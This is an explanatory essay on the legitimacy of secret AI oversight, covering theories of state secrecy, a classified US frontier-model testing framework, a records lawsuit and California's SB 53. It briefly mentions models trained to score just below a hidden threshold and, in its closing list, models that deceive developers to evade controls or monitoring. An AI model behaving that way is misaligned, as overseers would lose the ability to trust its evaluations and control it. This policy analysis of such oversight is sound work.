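# Legitimacy and public trust in AI oversight conducted out of public view

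## Why some oversight of AI is secret, and what it means to trust it

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI companies build and how they manage it. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies that make them. The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A government agency, a contracted firm or a panel of experts may run its own evaluations or read the developer's results, then give a view on whether the model is safe enough to release.

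Some oversight of AI happens out of public view. The United States has a classified framework for testing frontier models, and regulators, hired reviewers and experts with security clearances may all read material that they are not free to publish. Oversight is secret when its evidence, and often its criteria or conclusions, stay hidden from the public. Outsiders learn at most that somebody looked and was satisfied. They have to decide whether to believe that, and whether the people who looked had any right to decide for everyone else. Political philosophers argued about both questions long before frontier models existed, mostly in the context of spying and war.

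### Four reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that evaluation records can contain dangerous detail. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help somebody make a poison has to write down what a correct answer looks like and how close the model came to it. If a report quotes the model filling in a missing step of the recipe, every reader learns that step. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models that companies keep for internal use, adds that abilities in cyberattack and bioweapon design appear in those internal models first. Specialists have to judge case by case how much harm a given passage could do.

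Another reason for secrecy is that publishing a test can spoil it. Developers train models on much of the internet, so a published test tends to end up in the training data, and the score then partly measures memory. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. They propose hiding the questions and answer keys but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college admission test, already works roughly this way.

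The commercial reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. A thorough review of a model may reveal how the developer built it, or what it can do that a rival's model can't. AI Frontiers gives the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. A company whose internal model speeds up its research is unlikely to want competitors to read a detailed account of it.

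The last reason for secrecy is the developer's own security. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. A reviewer who checks how well a developer guards its models ends up with a list of weak points that would help another hacker.

These reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. The risk of spoiling tests justifies hiding the questions, but hardly justifies hiding the results. A security flaw needs to stay secret until the developer has fixed it. Trade secrecy protects the company under review, even though the review is meant to protect everyone else. The AI Frontiers commentary points out that the unreleased models that most need protection from thieves are also the ones whose dangers the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see. It recommends that the US government require developers to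 disclose more about them.

### Legitimacy, perceived legitimacy and trustworthiness

An authority is legitimate when it is entitled to decide. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they should accept its decisions. Polls can measure this belief, but whether the authority is in fact entitled to decide is a judgement about reasons. Trustworthiness is being competent, honest and reliable in a task, whether or not anyone believes it.

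People often misjudge who or what is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave two examples in a 2009 lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?* Professional investors as well as amateurs trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions. Parents in Britain and Germany distrusted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

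Legitimacy is also different from trustworthiness. A group of brilliant and scrupulous scientists could test every frontier model and be right every time without anyone having given them the authority to forbid a release. A regulator set up by a proper vote of an elected parliament has that authority but may be bad at its job. Either body could be popular or unpopular, regardless of its authority or competence.

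Political scientists also classify legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a decision-making procedure that is competent, accountable and open, and that gives the people affected a hearing. In her account, a good procedure can't make up for bad results or for citizens having no say, but a corrupt or incompetent one can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

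An AI overseer's input legitimacy depends on who created the body and who appoints its members. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether it ran the right tests and listened to objections, and its output legitimacy on whether it kept dangerous models off the market. Secrecy does the least damage to input legitimacy, since a legislature can vote in public to set up a body that works in private. It does the most damage to throughput legitimacy, because outsiders can't watch the procedure. The damage to output legitimacy falls between the two, because the public would notice a catastrophe but not a near miss.

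### Deciding in public what to keep secret

The best-known statement of the underlying problem is "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose argument Chinen (2009) sets out in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*. Citizens need to know what officials do in order to hold them to account, yet some policies stop working once they are public. A democracy could give up the policy or the accountability, but Thompson wanted to keep some of each by disclosing just enough. Officials can keep a policy secret temporarily and let the public judge it afterwards, or they can reveal part of it now and keep the rest secret.

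Thompson proposed settling which secrets deserve this treatment through second-order publicity, an open public decision about what officials may keep secret, who may keep it and for how long. The secrets themselves stay closed. *Publicity* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that illustrates the idea, a police raid, when discussing Immanuel Kant's principle that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding rule couldn't survive being public. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, and nobody thinks the raid unjust for that reason. But they can openly defend the general rule that they keep such dates secret. The entry also notes the weakness that almost any secret will pass if the rule is stated broadly enough.

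Thompson saw two kinds of case that his answer doesn't cover. In the first, even a general discussion would defeat the policy. In the second, the controversial part is specific to the case, officials can't reveal it without defeating the purpose, and the effects are irreversible. Secret AI oversight mostly avoids the first problem, since a parliament can debate whether the state should test models for help with bioweapons without helping anyone build one. The second is harder to avoid. If a developer lets the public download a model, nobody can recall the copies, and the argument over whether to allow it may depend on one test result that only the overseers have seen. For such cases Thompson could suggest only private review by trusted representatives or public debate in general terms, and he conceded that neither usually provides enough accountability. Chinen, who is more pessimistic about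 how this works in practice, argues that governments often declassify records decades too late to hold anybody responsible, and that officials can easily manipulate a debate that stays general.

In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska defends a version of Thompson's position. She argues that citizens authorise officials to decide within certain rules, rather than authorising each government decision on its merits, and are bound even by decisions they think mistaken. So they need to know the rules, but not the content of every decision. This argument covers only what she calls shallow secrets, where people know that officials are withholding something, and not deep secrets, whose existence officials also hide, because nobody can respect a restriction they have never heard of. By this standard, a secret test programme can be legitimate only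 if the government has publicly acknowledged that it exists.

Mokrosinska doesn't accept that need alone can justify secrecy. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, she objects to the common view that accountability must give way once a threat becomes serious enough, because each new threat then becomes a reason to lower the standard of accountability again, until none is left. She cites the British government's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war, under a veto for "exceptional circumstances". The Information Commissioner pointed out that the most important meetings would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska allows that a community may look back on a secret measure and have no reason to regret it, which vindicates the officials but doesn't mean their actions were justified at the time. She leaves open how a community would express such a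 verdict, though it would first have to find out what happened.

### Who watches the secret overseer

Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) largely argues that when officials can't open their files to everyone, opening them to a few independent people shifts the problem to those people without solving it. The book is about American national security, where the president holds the secrets and Congress wants to see them. In a short account of one of the book's chapters (2013), Sagar considers having a court or expert panel arbitrate between the two, and gives three objections.

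- The arbitrators would need political knowledge that outsiders lack. They would have to tell whether the president is hiding wrongdoing or merely hiding a delicate piece of diplomacy from a talkative committee member.
- There is no neutral way to weigh the costs of disclosure. An arbitrator who cares most about public participation will come out in a different place from one who cares most about security.
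- Because the decisions matter politically, people will try to capture the panel. The panel works behind closed doors, so citizens have no way of telling whether they have succeeded.

He wrote this before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that a secret court had approved American surveillance programmes. He thought his argument had predicted the criticism the court then received.

According to the Claremont Review of Books's review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar thinks that letting only a small core of legislators see everything wouldn't help, because nobody could observe their conduct either and they would become objects of suspicion themselves. Overseers also depend on the people they oversee for information. Jason Manosevitz, reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, describes this dependence as central to Sagar's case against Congress as a watchdog. Judges have a similar weakness.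 In a 1980 lawsuit, the CIA refused to say what it had paid some private lawyers, arguing that an enemy analyst could work out the size of a covert operation from the bill, and the court deferred to the agency.

The objection from political knowledge is somewhat weaker for AI, because whether a model can plan a cyberattack is a more technical question than whether a president is being devious. The objection from capture is just as strong. Evaluators may depend even more on the developers they oversee, since they can usually test only the version of a model that the developer hands over.

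There are partial replies. Mokrosinska's 2018 article recommends putting political opponents on oversight committees, as in Germany, where majority and minority parties take turns in the chair, and having several stages of review, so that a small group knows a larger one may read its work. These arrangements help by making misconduct riskier for the overseers, but citizens still can't see whether the overseers behaved well. Sagar found leakers and the press better than courts or Congress at exposing abuses, but he was uneasy about them too, because nobody elected them and they can't always judge what is safe to reveal.

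### Trustworthiness before trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British Parliament, O'Neill argues that we should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, judging in each case whether they are competent, honest and reliable at the particular task. For example, she trusts a certain schoolteacher to teach reading, but not to drive the school minibus. Officials who face public suspicion often say they need to rebuild trust, but O'Neill thinks this is the wrong aim, because more trust is no improvement if it goes to people like Madoff.

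Polls are little help in deciding whom to trust. They record general attitudes to whole professions, and whom other people trust is poor evidence of who deserves it. Trustworthiness is hard to observe because, as O'Neill says in the auditing lecture, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to get anywhere. So outsiders rely on indirect evidence, such as professional qualifications, declared conflicts of interest and audits. An audit gives second-order information, meaning information about how well somebody else did a job.

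O'Neill argues that any such system should make the people under scrutiny behave better and give non-experts evidence they can use. Many systems do only the first. Her example is the hospital consent form, which may protect the doctor from liability without giving the patient information they can understand. Simplifying the evidence has a drawback too, since a school league table is easy to read only because it treats every exam subject as equally hard. She also rejects a division in which professionals get audits and everyone else gets public relations, which secret oversight is in obvious danger of creating.

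In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted by the University of Cambridge, Onora O'Neill points out that people need trust only where guarantees are incomplete. She asks for a reason to trust rather than proof, and her favourite reason is that the trusted party is vulnerable. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without questions, and so stands to lose if the socks are bad.

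### What an "all clear" is worth

An example with invented numbers illustrates the "trust us" problem. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new model is safe. An overseer tests it in secret, then announces either "all clear" or a problem. A diligent overseer gives the all clear to 90% of safe models and, by mistake, to 20% of unsafe ones. A captured overseer, one that serves the developer or some other interest, always gives the all clear. The public can't tell which kind of overseer it has.

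Take a public that thinks the overseer is 90% likely to be diligent.

1. If the model is safe, the chance of an all clear is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91.
2. If the model is unsafe, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.
3. The chance that the model is safe and gets an all clear is 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728. The chance that it is unsafe and gets one anyway is 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056.
4. After an all clear, then, the chance that the model is safe is 0.728 ÷ (0.728 + 0.056), or about 93%.

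If the public puts the chance of diligence at only 30%, the same steps give 0.97 and 0.76, then 0.776 and 0.152, and finally about 84%.

| Public's belief that the overseer is diligent | All clear if model is safe | All clear if model is unsafe | Belief in safety after an all clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 93% |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 84% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

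The overseer may have done the same work in every row, but the announcement is worth no more than the evidence about the overseer, and in the bottom row it is worth nothing. Better science alone won't fix this. Even if the diligent overseer had a test with no false positives or false negatives, the public in the 30% row would still reach only 85% confidence.

Only a diligent overseer ever reports a problem, so a reported problem proves that the overseer is doing its job. It also cuts belief in the model's safety to 33% for anyone who thought diligence was possible at all. An unbroken run of all clears should lower confidence in the overseer. A diligent overseer would clear about 76% of models, so a public that began 90% confident in its overseer should be about 37% confident after all clears for ten separate models. This is a disadvantage for overseers whose successes nobody can see, because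 the problems they caught would have been their best evidence of diligence.

Institutions that work in secret have tried three main ways to give outsiders evidence about the overseer without revealing the secret. A public summary describes confidential findings but leaves out the protected detail. It helps to the extent that a captured overseer would find it hard to write a convincing one. An adversarial advocate is a person admitted to a closed proceeding to argue against the party that would otherwise be the only one heard. After-the-fact declassification releases the record once a set time has passed or the danger has gone. This usually comes too late to affect the decision about the model in question, but an overseer who knows that outsiders will one day read the file has something to lose.

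## The classified United States framework for testing frontier models

The United States government reviews some frontier models before their release, under a framework that it hasn't published. The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Congress didn't vote on it, because an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Much of the three-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government computers against hackers who use AI. Section 3, on testing, gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes.

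### Who sets the standard and who sees the result

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary arrangement for developers to hand over their models.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmarking process. It measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They also settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
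2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director in the White House, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the Defense Department.
3. Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section has no provision for telling Congress or the public.
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
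5. The government and the developer together choose these trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

In the second step, the "determination" could mean the threshold itself or the verdict on a particular model. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) interprets it as the verdict. Under either reading, the NSA helps write the test and its director makes the final decision on it.

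Handing over a model is voluntary, and section 3 rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. But developers have no choice about the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer who thinks the NSA has labelled its model wrongly can't use the order to sue either, because the last section says the order gives no one a right enforceable in court.

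An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said the cut to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. A major developer could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the danger. The service also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract thieves.

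### What the government stopped publishing

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August. A few days later the news site Axios reported that officials wouldn't release it, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described lawmakers attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

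By then the government's civilian testers had also stopped publishing their findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with AI companies to evaluate their models before release, and had published reports on the safety of certain systems. Hickok writes that, within days of the executive order, news came out that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, confirms that the centre no longer publishes its research. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

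The centre is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury its findings to please the industry, while others think direct access to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the findings had changed.

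In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence that not all developers want a weak tester. In July, before these questions, the Congressional Research Service had described two proposals that would change the rules. A 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would outline transparency and assessment frameworks for frontier models.

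CAISI had no duty to publish. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency, so the public reports depended on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. But the reports show that officials once thought they could publish some assessments safely. Anyone defending the halt needs to explain what changed, which the White House didn't do in its statement to the Associated Press.

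### The lawsuit for the missing documents

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes the aim as obtaining "the rules by which the federal government now governs" the technology, and Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* highlighted the complaint's phrase "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group also asked the court for a quick order requiring the records by 30 September.

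On 15 September it narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government runs with AI companies
- the documents identifying the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE.

The government responded on 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement between the two sides. They also provided a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the index in detail.

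| Records | Pages | Description in the index | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, offered as the record on legal authority | 5 |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model early, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

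Exemption 1 protects national security, and officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to it. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations, communications with the president and legal advice. Officials also said they couldn't black out the sensitive parts and release the rest, so they released none of the framework. None of the records in the index are terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

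Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, as the 1980 lawsuit over the CIA's lawyers' fees showed, so Protect Democracy may have a better chance of obtaining the records that officials are withholding on other grounds.

According to the index, officials began naming trusted partners for a covered model on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. They were either using rules they hadn't yet written up or making decisions without rules.

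### The case for keeping it secret

The October letter gives the government's reasons only as legal exemptions, so the full case for classification has to be pieced together. The strongest part concerns the test itself. A hostile government that knew which attacks the benchmark covers could work out which ones American testers can't detect. Hickok, a critic of the order, gives this as the reason for classifying the benchmark. A developer who knew the exact questions and the pass mark could also train a model to score just below it and so avoid the label.

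There is also a good argument for keeping the partners' identities secret. They are organisations with early access to models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, so hackers could use a list of them to work out where to look for a copy. Officials say they drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A company might not submit its list if a rival could get it with a freedom of information request. The framework is voluntary, so the government can't force companies to submit their lists, and confidentiality is part of what it offers in return.

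*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. Many of its best tools are highly classified, so insisting on openness might mean getting worse tests. This argument for secrecy is weaker than it looks, though, because the capacity of civilian testers depends on their budget, which the government sets at $10 million a year and could increase.

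A government might also want advance knowledge of new models for its own use. A column on the news site Semafor argued that the framework's real purpose is to give the US government this head start, which could help it both attack and defend computer systems. The government would want to keep that private in any case. If the column is right, the framework isn't mainly a safety check, and the public shouldn't take a model's release as a sign that it passed one.

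### What the critics object to

Few critics want the government to publish the test questions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should hide details that would help cyberattackers. It objects to hiding the definition of a covered model, the criteria and the names of the participants, none of which would help an attacker much. It argues that people evaluate AI models to get a second opinion on the developer's claims, and that this opinion doesn't reassure anyone if nobody can read it. It also asks whether a developer who made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model.

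Semafor's column may partly answer Cato, since a framework meant to give the government a head start doesn't fail just because it doesn't reassure the public. But the framework also affects who gets early access to powerful models, and people who don't get it are owed a reason, whatever the government's purpose.

Hickok criticizes the limits on who can check the NSA. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also expected freedom of information requests to fail, and so far she has been right. She compares the framework with drug and car regulation, where regulators publish their criteria and courts and outside experts can eventually see the records. The comparison suits the criteria much better than the test content, because publishing AI test content could help people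 cause harm in a way that publishing a crash test does not. She adds that few foreign governments will trust an American spy agency to certify the AI they use.

Protect Democracy is most worried about favouritism. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without any legislation authorising it to. The group wants rigorous testing of frontier models, but says this administration has punished companies before and shouldn't be trusted blindly. In August, a federal judge called the government's actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). That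 case involved different powers and isn't evidence that anyone has abused the testing framework, but it does make a secret list of favoured partners harder to accept on trust.

These critics aren't entirely independent of one another. Hickok's article appeared in Tech Policy Press, whose editor supported the lawsuit in Hendrix (2026), *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. But Cato, which usually wants less regulation of business, reached a similar conclusion about the secrecy.

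The Semafor column agrees that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but says people shouldn't conclude that the government is hiding something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It says the science of AI safety is about where aviation was in the 1920s, and private companies know more of it than the government does. This view fits fairly well with the framework being only seven pages long and with officials choosing partners before they had finished it. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would do little harm. VandeHei has also since reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or his sources, but if he is right, the government was hiding at least some decisions that mattered.

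### Which secrets the arguments justify

The government's reasons clearly justify withholding the test questions, the attack methods and the exact scores. They may also justify withholding the threshold, since a developer could aim just below a published number. But they don't justify withholding a plain description of what the threshold means, such as whether a covered model must be able to break into a well-defended network without human help.

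Secrecy about the legal basis is the hardest to defend. Officials claimed only Exemption 5 for the draft order, the sole record they offered on the subject. They did not claim national security or business confidentiality. The government has good reasons to keep a lawyer's advice to a president private, but it could do so and still state in a paragraph which law it relies on, without helping anyone carry out a cyberattack.

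The argument about hackers applies only partly to the participants. It applies to the names of the trusted partners, or at least the smaller and less well-defended ones, but not to how many there are, what kinds of organisation qualify or how officials choose between applicants. It hardly applies to the developers taking part, because the makers of frontier models are well known. Semafor has already named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with which the White House discussed the framework.

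The executive order itself does reasonably well by the standard of second-order publicity. It announced that a classified benchmark would exist and who would run it, which makes the benchmark a shallow secret in Mokrosinska's sense. But it set no limit on how long the secrecy should last, and officials then made the rules secret too, although Mokrosinska thinks citizens need to know them.

The reported rejections are a bigger problem, because section 3 creates no power to reject a model. The administration does have other tools. Cato mentions export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. If officials used powers like these against other models, the public can't tell which ones or why. If officials only asked developers to hold models back, the framework may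 be less voluntary in practice than it is on paper.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, and a shortcut that makes one of those problems easier weakens that protection. According to VandeHei, AI companies began privately telling the government in the summer of 2026 that they were finding such shortcuts faster than expected, and the conversations stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they hadn't broken encryption, but might plausibly do so with enough computing power.

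The NSA then reportedly asked the companies to stop. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their work on cryptography (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said Google's work had been paused since November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been paused since October. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

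The public heard about the weaknesses on 2 December. The NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", citing private disclosures by AI companies, and called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread. But Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the situation was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value. An official told Caputo,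 Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI tried to clear things up in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the federal standards institute. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They didn't mention a pause, though they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop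 adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Outsiders can check only a little of this. They can confirm that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and, later, see whether the two companies move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, as promised. They can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because nobody has named an affected algorithm, and they can't check whether the companies reported "promptly" without knowing the dates. The NSA has not confirmed that it asked for a pause, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when".

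Outsiders were able to assess another discovery from the same week because they had the details. On 30 November Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and it has published papers on the work. Independent cryptographers concluded that the attack isn't practical and doesn't affect the encryption used today. The companies say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to those papers, so the cryptographers' conclusion doesn't show how serious the secret weaknesses are.

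There is still a decent case that the secrecy worked. Publishing the weaknesses before people had replaced the affected systems would have helped criminals. The companies reported weaknesses in a technology that everyone uses, and the NSA passed on a warning, which is some evidence that neither was simply hiding problems. The NSA's warning is especially reassuring because a codebreaking agency might prefer that its targets keep using weak encryption. VandeHei thinks the government's response was smart. But the companies found these weaknesses themselves, so the episode is better evidence of their candour than of the NSA's ability to test models.

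The secrecy also has no end date, and the joint statement doesn't commit either company to publishing its methods later. Once most systems have switched to post-quantum encryption, there will be less reason to hide the weaknesses, and cryptographers could then check whether the warnings were accurate. Some reason will remain, because anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still use the weaknesses to read them.

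The NSA is now considering stricter rules, according to Reuters. Companies might have to show the agency any significant codebreaking result first, and people doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry might need American security clearances. A right to see results first would put the NSA's interest in breaking codes in conflict with the public's interest in fixing them, and nobody outside the agency would know how it had chosen. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models are by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. The other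 said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classifies it.

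## Confidential safety reports to regulators, with summaries for the public

The classified federal framework gives the public almost nothing to read apart from the order that created it. California and the European Union also let officials see confidential material, but they require developers to publish something too. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal duty to publish, but it often does. How much outsiders can learn depends on who writes the public version and whether anyone compares it with the original.

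### What developers publish in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take over 10^26 computing operations to train. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

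Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of these risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The developer writes both documents. It may redact them to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, although the Act doesn't require it to show that information to anyone. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

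Outsiders can hold a company to a published framework, even a vague one. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released its latest coding model. OpenAI rejects the accusation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Whoever is right, the group could make a specific complaint because the commitments were public. Nobody outside the government can make such a complaint under the federal framework.

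### What goes only to the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal that the office uses to receive these summaries and incident reports confidentially. The summaries are useful because officials otherwise hear little about internal models.

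But the state gets only a summary of the assessment, written by the company under review, and only staff with a specific need to know may read reports on internal use. These summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The office may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but not the internal-use summaries. The annual report that the office must write doesn't cover them either. So the Act gives the public no way to learn what the summaries contain.

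California does fairly well by the standard of second-order publicity. The state constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access to records, and they did so in the Act itself, saying that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. People can read that reason and argue with it. But the exemption never expires, so a three-year-old summary about a retired model stays as secret as a new one, even though it will usually be much less dangerous.

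### What the first annual report can show

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, using "anonymized and aggregated information". The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures. The state's register of required reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists the first due date for the incident report and showed no filings when last checked in August 2026.

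It's still possible to say something about what the first report will contain, because the Act defines what counts as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
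- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

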